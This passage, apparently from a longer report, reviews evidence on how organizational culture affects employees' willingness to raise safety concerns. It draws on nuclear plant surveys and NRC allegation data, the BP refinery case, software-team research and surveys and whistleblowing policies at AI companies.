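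Accidents that lower morale don't fully explain the link. In Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis, the correlation was stronger in studies that measured climate before the accidents (0.35 in size) than in studies that asked about past accidents (0.22), although only six studies measured climate first. Single studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. Zohar found that the climate of work groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that safe behavior predicted the next year's accident rate, but climate did not. Mearns and colleagues found correlations in the expected direction across 13 offshore oil and gas installations, but none was significant. With so few installations, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, which is more than any of the meta-analyses would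 lead us to expect.

Accident rates are a poor measure of how readily workers report problems. A plant can record few injuries because its work is safe, because it is lucky, or because injured workers don't report them.

### Concerns raised with the nuclear regulator

Morrow and colleagues had a better measure: the records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Anyone who works at an American nuclear plant can take a safety concern to the NRC, which calls it an allegation. These allegations count as whistleblowing as this report uses the term.

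In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant site to take an online survey. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 percent of those operating in the country. The survey had 60 statements in nine groups, rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. Six statements covered willingness to raise concerns, including one about not being afraid to report one's own mistakes to a supervisor. Another group, "questioning attitude", covered whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect nuclear safety. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with the site's record for 2010 and 2011.

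This table shows some of the correlations, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant.

| Survey score | Concerns taken to the NRC, 2010 | Same, 2011 | Injury rate, 2010 | Same, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole survey | −0.21 | −0.36* | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | −0.16 | −0.38* | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Questioning attitude | −0.41* | −0.48* | −0.11 | −0.33* |
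| Management commitment to safety | −0.24 | −0.38* | −0.01 | −0.23 |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.14 |

Plants where staff were more willing to raise concerns internally had fewer concerns reach the regulator the following year. The relationship was strongest for questioning attitude, which is close to a rating of how well colleagues report problems. Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers turn to the NRC when they lose confidence in the plant's own process. If so, a company may have good internal channels if few employees go to a regulator, and it should check whether employees still trust those channels if the number suddenly rises.

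Another possible explanation is that a well-run plant has fewer problems to complain about. The researchers also used the total number of allegations at each site, which tends to be higher at sites with more workers.

The 2011 figures are more trustworthy than those for 2010. In 2010, the average site had six allegations and one site had 66. That site alone accounts for about 80 percent of the variation between sites, so the 2010 correlations depend mostly on how its staff answered the survey. In 2011, no site had more than 16 allegations.

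Common-method bias is much less of a worry here than in most hospital surveys, because the NRC's counts don't come from the survey. The overall survey score also correlated with other outside measures, including unplanned reactor shutdowns (−0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011). Thirteen of the score's 22 correlations with plant performance were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

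The exception was the injury rate, which did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. It averaged 0.10 per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly one injury a year for every 1,000 full-time workers, so a single fall on the stairs can double a plant's rate. Injuries may also have little to do with the risks that make nuclear plants dangerous.

### Small differences between people, useful differences between plants

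In hospitals, the organization or ward accounted for 4 percent or less of the variation in speaking up and silence. The figures from the nuclear survey are similar. The statistics that Morrow and colleagues report imply that the site accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in individual workers' overall scores and about 2 percent of the variation in their willingness to raise concerns.

Yet the site averages for willingness correlated at −0.38 with the next year's allegations. Both results can be true because averaging over some 46 people cancels out much of the differences between individuals. A plant's average is almost no help in predicting whether a particular technician will speak up, but it can roughly predict how many of the plant's workers will go to the regulator. If we picked two plants at random, the one with the higher willingness score would have had fewer allegations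 about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The survey measured safety climate rather than culture type, such as clan or hierarchy, so it supports asking staff directly whether they feel able to raise concerns.

### The chilling effect

The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* defines such an environment as one where the employer encourages staff to raise concerns, reviews those concerns promptly, gives them the right priority, resolves them and tells the person who raised them what happened. Much of this definition is about what the employer does after someone speaks up, which fits the hospital evidence that people report more when they hear back.

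A "chilling effect" occurs when workers keep concerns to themselves because they believe a colleague suffered for raising one. In its policy statement, the NRC (1996) calls retaliation for raising concerns unlawful and warns that it can discourage people who were never its target. Because the effect depends on what workers believe, a transfer unrelated to a complaint can cause it if the transfer looks like punishment.

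In the earlier example, an engineer deciding whether to report a faulty safety test stayed silent when the perceived chance of retaliation rose from 20 to 30 percent. Hearing that a colleague was sidelined could easily raise an employee's estimate by that much. Punishing one person may therefore stop a whole department from reporting concerns.

Between July and September 2026, NRC inspectors reviewed documents and interviewed staff at Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant that its owner, Holtec, is preparing to restart. According to NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026), most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, had a "chilled work environment". Employees in those departments hesitated to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation. Plant leaders could have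 spotted the problem in their own records, and their attempts to fix it had not worked.

Worryingly, one of the two departments was quality assurance, whose job is to find faults in other people's work. Staff there have more to report than most and are more likely to annoy someone by reporting it. Safety testers at an AI company are in a similar position.

People at Palisades also took more concerns to the regulator during this time. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists one in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, the most of any American reactor site this year. This fits Morrow and colleagues' explanation, which predicts that more people will go outside the organization as trust within it declines. But preparing for a restart probably also brought more workers and more problems to the site. We also can't treat the count as independent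 confirmation of the inspectors' findings, because the NRC opened the inspection after receiving information through several routes, which may have included the allegations.

A survey average for the whole plant might have hidden the problem, since most people felt free to speak. Culture type would have been even less useful for finding it, because the two chilled departments are in the same company and under the same plant leadership as the others.

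Regulators can have this problem too. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that an internal study shows a chilled environment at the NRC.

### Spanish plants have clear rules and less freedom to object

Badia, Navajas and Losilla (2020), in *Safety Culture in the Spanish Nuclear Power Plants*, analyzed answers from 4,326 workers at three companies, drawn from a survey of nearly everyone in Spain's nuclear industry. On a seven-point scale, workers gave an average of 5.89 for the importance of safety in their organization, but 4.69 for a safety conscious work environment, which included items such as whether they can openly question their managers' decisions.

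The two averages come from different questions, so the gap between them is weak evidence on its own. The spread of the answers is more informative. Workers largely agreed that safety mattered (a standard deviation of 0.77) but disagreed about how free they were to raise concerns (1.42). If the answers follow a bell curve, fewer than 1 percent of workers rated the importance of safety below the midpoint of the scale, while about 31 percent rated their freedom to raise concerns below it.

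Contractors felt less free than the plants' own employees, with averages of 4.47 and 5.07. That 0.60-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between the three companies (0.23 points). Contractors may well feel easier to replace.

The difference between contractors and employees doesn't seem to come from how they see the culture. Badia, Navajas and Losilla (2020), in *Organizational Culture and Subcultures in the Spanish Nuclear Industry*, used the Organizational Culture Inventory, a 120-item questionnaire that sorts the behavior an organization expects of its members into three clusters. "Constructive" cultures encourage cooperation, "passive/defensive" ones encourage pleasing superiors and waiting for others to act, and "aggressive/defensive" ones encourage competing and opposing new ideas. At the power plants, contractors and employees gave practically the same scores on all three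 clusters. Two groups can therefore describe the same culture and still differ in how free they feel to object, probably because one has more to lose.

The inventory's clusters don't match the four culture types exactly, though some of its 12 narrower styles come close. Across the industry, the "affiliative" style, which resembles clan values, scored highest, and the "competitive" style, which resembles market values, scored lowest. The "conventional" and "dependent" styles, in which people follow the rules and wait for instructions, as in a hierarchy, also scored high. Spanish nuclear organizations therefore seem to combine clan and hierarchy, which none of the four groups in Colley and colleagues' survey did. Badia and colleagues ask whether nuclear safety might partly depend on the rule-following side, but their study only describes the culture and didn't measure reporting.

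### When reporting is itself a rule

An organization can make reporting one of its rules. A technician who finds a valve in the wrong position then doesn't have to decide whether to be a troublemaker, because procedure requires a report. This weakens the case against hierarchy, which is based on the assumption that rules and ranks make people keep quiet.

Such a rule could change the engineer's decision in several ways. In the earlier example, an engineer with only a 20 percent chance of being heard stayed silent because speaking up was worth 10 and the expected harm from retaliation was 12. Suppose the company now makes it an offense to leave a known fault unreported. If the engineer sees a 10 percent chance of getting caught and rates the penalty at 40, the expected penalty for silence is 4. Avoiding that penalty raises the value of speaking up to 14, which is more than the 12. A rule that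 obliges managers to answer every report could also raise the chance of being heard. Colleagues may be more forgiving too, since the engineer was only following procedure.

A reporting rule is hard to enforce when the company can't tell that someone stayed silent. It can check whether someone logged a failed test, because the test leaves a record, but not whether someone had an unspoken doubt about the test's design. A reporting rule should therefore work well for events that are easy to define, such as a valve in the wrong position or a mismatched version number, and badly for judgments and suspicions. A rule also can't make people feel free to speak. The law forbids retaliation, but in its guidance the NRC expects plants to maintain a safety conscious work environment "although not required by regulation".

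American nuclear workers agree more strongly that they have a duty to report safety concerns than that they can do so without fear or will be rewarded for it. In the survey by Morrow and colleagues, the items on personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7, the highest score of the nine groups of items. Willingness to raise concerns averaged 5.81. Management commitment, which includes whether the plant routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues, had the lowest average, 5.07.

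Answers about personal responsibility also barely predicted how many concerns went to the NRC, because they were almost the same at every plant. The duty might still raise reporting across the whole industry, but showing that would require comparing nuclear plants with an industry that has no such duty.

The NRC wrote in 1996 that the nuclear industry raises and resolves hundreds of concerns every day. That volume is some evidence that workers in rule-bound workplaces do speak up. But nobody knows how many concerns workers kept to themselves, so we can't tell from this number how likely they were to report one.

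The Spanish data are mixed on whether clear rules and openness go together. About 88 percent of workers in interviews and group discussions said their plant had well-defined rules and procedures. Employees rated the rules as clearer than contractors did and also felt freer to raise concerns, which suggests that clear rules and openness can go together. But among the three companies, the one with the clearest rules scored lowest on freedom to raise concerns, and the one with the least clear rules scored highest. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion, and those scores differed very little.

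Palisades shows most clearly that rules can get staff to follow procedures without removing the fear of raising concerns. The NRC's inspectors found no violations, and they reported that staff throughout the plant follow procedures and understand that they must stop and ask questions when unsure. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reports that this is one reason the regulator still has confidence in the restart, which is going ahead. Yet in two departments that shared this respect for procedure, there was also a fear of raising concerns.

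So a rule-bound organization can probably get its staff to log clearly defined events, but it can still frighten them out of raising more contentious concerns. This fits the Dutch hospital study, in which enforcing rules was clearly linked to safety climate but not to psychological safety.

### Fear without hierarchy at BP

The same problem can occur in an organization that gives its managers more discretion. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured at least 170. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) describes how an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined the company's safety culture through interviews, refinery visits, documents and a survey. The panel focused on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks, rather than slips and falls.

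In a passage from its 2007 report that CBS News quotes, the Baker panel wrote that BP's American refining business had a short-term focus, decentralized management and an "entrepreneurial culture". It left a lot to the discretion of refinery managers without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. In terms of the Competing Values Framework, which the panel didn't use, this sounds like an adhocracy with some market culture.

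Even so, the panel found that a significant number of hourly workers said incidents, near misses and safety concerns sometimes went unreported, according to The Independent. The main reason was fear of repercussions, and in some cases workers thought the refinery wouldn't act on a report. They said that those who spoke up were sometimes "branded as troublemakers and given less attractive work". Nurses also keep quiet because they fear repercussions or think reporting is futile.

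We can't tell from the interviews how common the silence was, since "a significant number" isn't a percentage. The panel also began its work after a fatal explosion, when workers had good reason to remember ignored warnings. And refinery crews may have been as hierarchical as any others, even if the head office was "entrepreneurial". Still, the case makes it hard to argue that having fewer rules is enough to get people to speak up. The Department of Energy (2007) took the findings seriously enough to issue an advisory to its own facilities.

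### A possible natural experiment

The American nuclear industry may soon provide a better test of whether rules support reporting. In a September letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) describes a wholesale revision covering 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The NRC has also reset its system for overseeing reactors. If any of these changes loosens what plants must record or how they must respond, researchers could compare reporting before and after it, ideally at plants that adopt the change at different times.

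Researchers would need a measure that the revision does not affect. Automatic records of equipment faults would be better than inspection findings, whose number could fall just because inspectors look for less. They could check what share of the recorded faults workers had also reported, and whether that share fell after the rules changed.

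## Reporting problems in software organizations

Many people at AI companies are software engineers, so evidence from software teams might apply to them more directly than evidence from hospital wards or refineries. The best-known research on culture in software uses a scheme by the sociologist Ron Westrum rather than the Competing Values Framework. Westrum's scheme sorts organizations by how they treat unwelcome information.

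### Westrum's three cultures

In 1988, Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and health care, described three types of organization. IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* explains that a pathological organization runs on power and fear, and its members hoard or distort information for political reasons. A bureaucratic organization follows its rules, and its departments protect their turf. A generative organization puts its mission first.

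The types differ most clearly in how they treat people who bring bad news. Pathological organizations punish them, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train people to report bad news.

Westrum also lists six ways to respond to a sign of trouble. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example reports the faulty safety test. Managers could order the engineer to keep quiet (suppression), isolate the engineer so the news doesn't spread (encapsulation), or play the problem down (public relations). They could also rerun only that test (local fix), check every other test for the same mistake (global fix), or find out why the system allowed the mistake (inquiry). Westrum associates suppression with pathological organizations, global fixes and inquiry with generative ones, and the other three responses with bureaucratic ones.

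The scheme only partly matches the four culture types.

| Westrum's type | Closest of the four types | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | None | Fear and power struggles can occur in any of the four |
| Bureaucratic | Hierarchy | A hierarchy values order, but its departments need not guard their turf or ignore messengers |
| Generative | A mixture of clan and adhocracy | It also shares the market culture's interest in performance |

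Some researchers also call hierarchy culture "bureaucratic", which makes it look closer to Westrum's bureaucratic type than it is. A nuclear plant that answers every safety report in writing is a hierarchy, but it treats people who report problems much as a generative organization would. The two schemes also differ in purpose, since Westrum's types run from bad to good, while each of the four culture types is supposed to have its own strengths.

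We expect Westrum's scheme to predict reporting better than the four types do, because it defines cultures partly by how they treat messengers. But this also makes the prediction less informative. If staff report more problems in organizations that don't punish them for it, we learn little about which other features encourage reporting. Westrum considers Edmondson's study of eight hospital units a striking confirmation of the scheme, but acknowledges that systematic tests are rare.

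### The DORA surveys

DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, turned Westrum's scheme into a questionnaire. *Accelerate*, a book by the program's founders, describes the method. According to *Measuring and Changing Culture*, a reader's notes on the book, respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover whether people actively seek information, share responsibilities and welcome new ideas; whether the organization rewards collaboration across departments; whether failure leads to inquiry; and whether people can report bad news without being punished. The culture score is the average of the answers. In 2016, 31 percent of the sample counted as pathological, 48 percent as bureaucratic and 21 percent as generative.

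An average can hide the answer that matters most for safety. If an engineer gives the statement about messengers a 1 and the other five statements a 7, the average is still 6 out of 7. A company that wants to know whether people dare to report problems should look at the score for the messenger statement separately.

A more generative culture reportedly predicts better software delivery, which DORA measures by such things as how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) also reports that teams in generative cultures scored 30 percent higher on organizational performance. That is a large difference, but it comes from survey answers and doesn't mean 30 percent more profit. The same respondents described both their culture and their performance, so common-method bias may have inflated the difference.

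DORA's main outcome is delivery performance, not the reporting of hazards. A generative team might deliver quickly because its members raise problems early, when they are easy to fix, or because few concerns ever hold up a release. Delivery figures can't show which explanation is correct.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI makes well-run organizations better and badly run ones worse. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) says that getting the benefits of AI depends on both technical and cultural factors.

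Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI lets teams deliver more software but often reduces stability. This makes the number of reports an even less reliable measure of openness, because more faulty releases would produce more reports even if staff were no more open.

### Bad news about failing projects

Research on failing software projects examines a decision close to the one an AI lab engineer faces, which is whether to report a problem. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) cites the failure of the CONFIRM project, in which several team members knew about technical and performance problems that senior management never learned about. Researchers call this reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect".

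Researchers usually study whether people report problems in software projects by using invented scenarios. Participants imagine working on a troubled project, then rate how willing they would be to tell their boss. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) examined whether willingness to report depended on the likely impact of a failure and on whether someone had behaved wrongly. In *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, Keil, Smith and colleagues examined the effects of the organization's climate and of information asymmetry, meaning that staff know things about the project that their managers don't. Park reports that the model in the first paper accounted for 24 percent of the variation in willingness to report, and the model in the second for 38 percent.

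Not all of these findings have replicated consistently. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. As before, participants who thought the bad news ought to come out felt more responsible for reporting it internally. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. In Park's later experiments, though, people who felt responsible were more willing to tell their boss. We therefore can't assume that giving employees a stronger sense of duty will lead them to speak to their managers.

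Park tested whether people report more readily when they can blame someone else. 159 students imagined finding major defects in one of two software modules. Either an outside vendor had built the faulty module or the student was responsible for it, and the delivery date was either one month or 12 months away.

Students who thought they could show that the defects weren't their fault were more willing to report them. The direct standardized coefficient was 0.16, and an indirect path added another 0.10 (0.35 × 0.61 × 0.49). On that path, students felt more strongly that the boss ought to know, which made them feel more responsible for telling. This matters because the person who knows most about a flaw is often the one who caused it.

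Urgency had no significant direct effect on willingness to report, although students who saw the problem as more urgent felt more strongly that the boss ought to know. But the experiment didn't create much contrast in urgency. Students rated it at about 5 out of 7 even with 12 months left, compared with 6.4 with one month left.

Common-method bias could still affect these results despite random assignment, because Park's coefficients relate students' perceptions of blame and urgency to other answers in the same questionnaire instead of comparing the groups. Park ran a statistical check and found little sign of bias, but such checks can miss it.

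### A manager's reaction matters more than structure

Another of Park's experiments is more useful for the question of culture, because it randomly varied the organization itself. The 250 students in the analysis imagined being a software developer who discovers a small bug in a contractor's module. The invented company differed in three ways:

- Decisions were either centralized, with no formal channel for concerns, or decentralized, with several formal channels, including a web-based reporting system.
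- The project manager either welcomed bad news and asked for it, or rejected it and never asked.
- Top managers were either similar to the student in ethnicity, age and gender, or different.

Park measured the "climate of silence", the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. An unreceptive manager contributed most to it (coefficient 0.48), compared with dissimilar top managers (0.18) and centralized decisions without formal channels (0.14). Students who perceived a stronger climate of silence were less willing to report the bug (−0.56).

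We can combine these estimates to compare the effects on willingness. Including the indirect paths through students' sense of responsibility, a receptive manager would raise willingness by about 0.64 standard deviations, and a decentralized structure with formal channels by about 0.19. (This assumes groups of equal size, and that the manager and the structure affect willingness only through the climate.)

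We can't infer much about hierarchy culture from the small effect of structure, because the experiment varied centralization and formal reporting channels together, and real hierarchies often separate them. A hierarchy may centralize its decisions and still have many formal channels for reporting. If centralization discourages reporting and formal channels encourage it, such a company could do as well as the decentralized one. Park would have had to vary the two features independently to find out.

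Futility again seems to matter more than fear. Students' willingness to report correlated at 0.65 with the belief that speaking up would be worth the effort, but at only 0.38 with the belief that it wouldn't endanger their careers. However, the question about effort is close to a question about willingness to report, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

These results show what students say they would do about an imaginary bug. The students had an average of about four years' work experience, but their jobs and friendships weren't at stake. Park also dropped 60 of the original 310 participants because they had misunderstood the scenario or left the questionnaire incomplete. If some conditions were harder to understand than others, dropping these people could have distorted the comparison. Random assignment supports the claim that a manager's behavior affects the climate, but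 it can't show that the climate affects willingness to report, since Park measured both in the same questionnaire.

In real companies, bad news can also be ignored after someone reports it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* warns that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior managers, and that executives often ignore the bad news they do receive.

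More oversight doesn't always improve reporting. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects in which the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in its reports. The auditors saw this as deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the team even more defensive. An AI company that appoints safety reviewers could start the same cycle if engineers don't see the value of the reviews.

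### Psychological safety in software teams

In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. The studies mostly linked psychological safety to productivity, software quality, innovation, satisfaction, collaboration and communication. *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025), another review, calls for studies that follow teams over time and for meta-analyses that combine effect sizes. Without these, it is hard to say how much psychological safety matters or whether it comes before the good results.

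Some studies look more directly at raising problems. *The role of psychological safety in promoting software quality in agile teams* combined 20 interviews with a survey of 423 people. Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi (2025) report in *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* that the study found psychologically safe teams seem to speak up about quality problems, admit their mistakes and learn from them. This is encouraging, but most software quality problems are not hazards.

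In software, too, psychological safety seems to be more closely related to silence than to speaking up. *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023) describes a planned survey to test this. The researchers published their hypotheses and questions before collecting data, which makes it harder to select only the results that fit. Sesari and colleagues report that the completed study, by Sánchez-Gordón and others, confirmed the pattern.

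Sesari and colleagues also compared survey answers with a record of what people did. They studied open-source projects, where contributors propose code changes through "pull requests" that others discuss and then accept or reject. The researchers chose nine signs of psychological safety that might be visible in these discussions and combined them into an index, using 60,685 pull requests from 26 projects. They also asked 57 contributors how safe they felt and how often they experienced the same nine things.

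All nine survey answers were positively associated with how safe contributors felt, but the index based on their discussions was not significantly associated with it. As with the European hospitals, the relationship disappeared when one measure came from outside the survey. The comparison covered only 14 projects, some with a single respondent, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. The index may also be a poor measure, since a long discussion can be either a friendly exchange or an argument. Still, an AI company shouldn't assume that analyzing its engineers' messages will show how safe they feel.

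None of the software experiments and surveys described here sorted companies into the four culture types, so they can't show whether people report more in a clan culture than in a market culture. They show only that the manager's reaction and the expected benefit of speaking up are likely to matter in both.

### Blameless incident reviews

Many software companies review serious failures without looking for a culprit. Suppose the company releases its model without rerunning the faulty safety test, and users then discover a dangerous flaw. Once engineers have limited the damage, someone who wasn't involved leads the review. The participants build a timeline from logs, messages and memory. For each decision, they ask what the person who made it knew at the time and why it seemed reasonable. They may learn that the test script selects an older model by default and that the results page doesn't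 show the version number.

The participants then write a report and agree on repairs, such as a check that blocks a release if the version numbers don't match. Each repair gets an owner and a deadline, and someone later checks whether it works. The review is "blameless" because the company promises not to punish people for honest mistakes or for describing them openly. People still have to explain what they did, and the promise needn't cover sabotage.

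*Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a case at a large technology company in which a configuration change triggered a failure that affected millions of users. The team's report set out the contributing factors, the lessons and the steps it planned to prevent a repeat. Sillito and Pope use published incident reports and interviews to study how organizations learn from such failures, not whether reviewing them makes staff report more problems.

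The evidence that blameless reviews increase reporting is indirect. These reviews combine protection from punishment with feedback about errors, both of which hospital researchers have studied. Of the two, only feedback significantly predicted more reports in the Lebanese hospital survey. If software organizations are similar, visible repairs after a review may matter more than avoiding blame. Manzoor and colleagues conclude more generally that evidence on whether practices for building psychological safety work, and whether their effects last, remains limited.

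Reviews like this also start too late for many near misses. Sillito and Pope study failures serious enough to lead to a formal review and a published report, and by then everyone knows something went wrong. If the engineer keeps quiet about the faulty test and nothing bad happens, the company has no failure to review. A good review might still encourage the next person to speak up, because it shows how the company treats people who admit mistakes. The company could also hold short reviews of near misses.

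Regular meetings may make it easier for staff to raise problems. Teams that use Scrum, a common agile method for organizing software work, hold a "retrospective" after each work cycle to discuss how it went. Bessah and Deneckère, in *Psychological Safety as a Perceived Outcome of Agile Practices*, asked 62 people how much each Scrum meeting helped them speak freely. Retrospectives averaged 4.3 out of 5, ahead of daily meetings (3.8), reviews of the finished work (3.4) and planning meetings (3.3). These are opinions from a small group recruited partly through agile communities and LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 34 percent said that psychological safety was not due to agile methods, and only 11 percent said that it mainly was.

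### When failures are cheap and reversible

Most software failures are easy to fix. If a new button crashes a shopping site, engineers can restore the previous version within minutes. People may report such a bug readily because nobody loses much by acting on the report.

The earlier model of the decision to speak up shows why this readiness might not extend to safety. The engineer with the faulty safety test stayed silent because speaking up was worth 10 and the expected harm from retaliation was 12. Suppose the same engineer finds an ordinary bug with an expected harm of 2. The repair takes ten minutes, so the chance of being heard is 90 percent, and speaking up is worth 1.8. The chance of retaliation is 2 percent, so the expected harm from it is 1.2 (2 percent of 60), and the engineer reports the bug.

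Higher stakes could also make people more willing to report problems. *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality on IT project*, another scenario experiment, found that people who expected a failure to have a greater impact felt more strongly that someone ought to report the project's status, which in turn made them more willing to report it. But in the replication by Petter and colleagues, people who saw a project as riskier weren't necessarily more likely to think someone ought to report its status. The seriousness of a hazard therefore may not be enough to overcome an employee's reluctance to report it.

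Software teams also get regular practice with failure. If a team releases 200 changes a month and 5 percent fail, it has ten chances a month to learn that admitting a mistake is safe. An AI company that releases a few major models a year has far fewer chances to learn what happens to someone who asks for a delay. Software failures are also often obvious, because a monitoring system raises an alarm or customers complain, but a subtle flaw in a safety test may stay hidden unless someone mentions it.

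DORA's measures are better suited to failures that can be reversed. One of them is how quickly a team recovers from a faulty release, which makes sense for a shopping site. Recovery time means little if an AI model's release has already caused permanent harm, or if outsiders have downloaded the model and the company can't get it back.

The findings about people probably apply to safety reporting better than the findings about performance do. Being ignored or facing a manager's anger can discourage an engineer from reporting bugs or safety concerns. An AI company could test how similar the two kinds of reporting are by using automatic records to find mismatched tests, then comparing the share that staff reported before minor updates and before major releases. If staff reported 60 percent of the mismatches before minor updates but only 20 percent before major releases, their openness about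 everyday bugs would be a poor predictor of whether they report problems that could delay a launch.

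## What is known about raising concerns inside AI companies

No published study seems to have measured both culture type and reporting inside a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable models. The evidence consists of a few surveys and interviews, the companies' written policies, some recent laws, and several cases in which employees made their disagreements public. It shows which routes are open to an engineer who discovers a faulty safety test and what might discourage the engineer from using them, but not how often people in that position stay silent.

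### Surveys of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by a firm called Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82 percent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

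The 82 percent figure is the share of people who have ever stayed silent, not the share of concerns that people withhold. Suppose every employee has one concern a month for two years and raises it 93 percent of the time. The chance of speaking up all 24 times is 0.93 to the power of 24, or about 18 percent. So 82 percent of employees would have stayed silent at least once, and about half of all employees more than once. The figure would also be 82 percent if employees had only two concerns each and withheld more than half of them.

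The question also covered more than safety. An employee who said nothing about an exaggerated product demo would count the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous flaw, and nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. It is unclear how many people answered and who counted as an "AI worker", so the result may have little relevance to OpenAI or Anthropic.

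Fear seems to matter more in AI companies than in hospitals, where staff more often kept quiet because they thought speaking up was futile. But AI company staff were asked only about silence that "felt professionally risky", which leaves out anyone who kept quiet because they thought nobody would listen.

A better survey is under way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous questionnaire for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how they expect others to evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. AIWI also includes trivial questions that only employees should be able to answer, to keep outsiders from distorting the results.

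AIWI has promised a report, but the survey won't show whether culture type predicts reporting. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. People with a grievance may also be more likely to take part.

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff and contractors at AI companies. *AI Companies*, its campaign page calling on the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of these insiders didn't know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would be ineffective or make their working life harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to a former insider, managers automatically found out when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing.

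These interviews show what might keep people from reporting, such as not wanting to be seen looking up the procedure. They can't show how common each obstacle is, because AIWI gives no numbers and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are not a random sample. In *Call on AI companies*, a post about the same campaign, AIWI also mentions an "okay" impression of the system in at least one company.

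Companies could run such surveys themselves, but not all welcome outside interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

Other research on the subject offers less so far. A researcher has been recruiting interns and junior staff at AI safety organizations for *Prestige Tax*, a four-minute survey on whether people censor themselves in front of famous colleagues. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may hold back when outside reviewers ask questions, because they stand to gain from a release or a rising company valuation, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, but has no data on how much employees hold back.

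*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have a "strong speak-up culture", using their published safety frameworks instead of answers from staff. OpenAI got 25 percent because its framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. OpenAI had promised both in a separate policy since 2024. The score therefore depends on what OpenAI repeated in its framework, and has little to do with whether its engineers speak up.

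### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and a much longer version in January 2026. In a statement about the new version, OpenAI (2026) says that employees have been able to raise concerns anonymously through a 24-hour "Integrity Line" since April 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a resentful manager could use to disguise retaliation.

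The policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Normally within two business days | No stated deadline |
| What OpenAI examines | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Feedback | Normally an update within 30 days, then word of the outcome | Word that the review has ended |
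| Possible escalation | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee |

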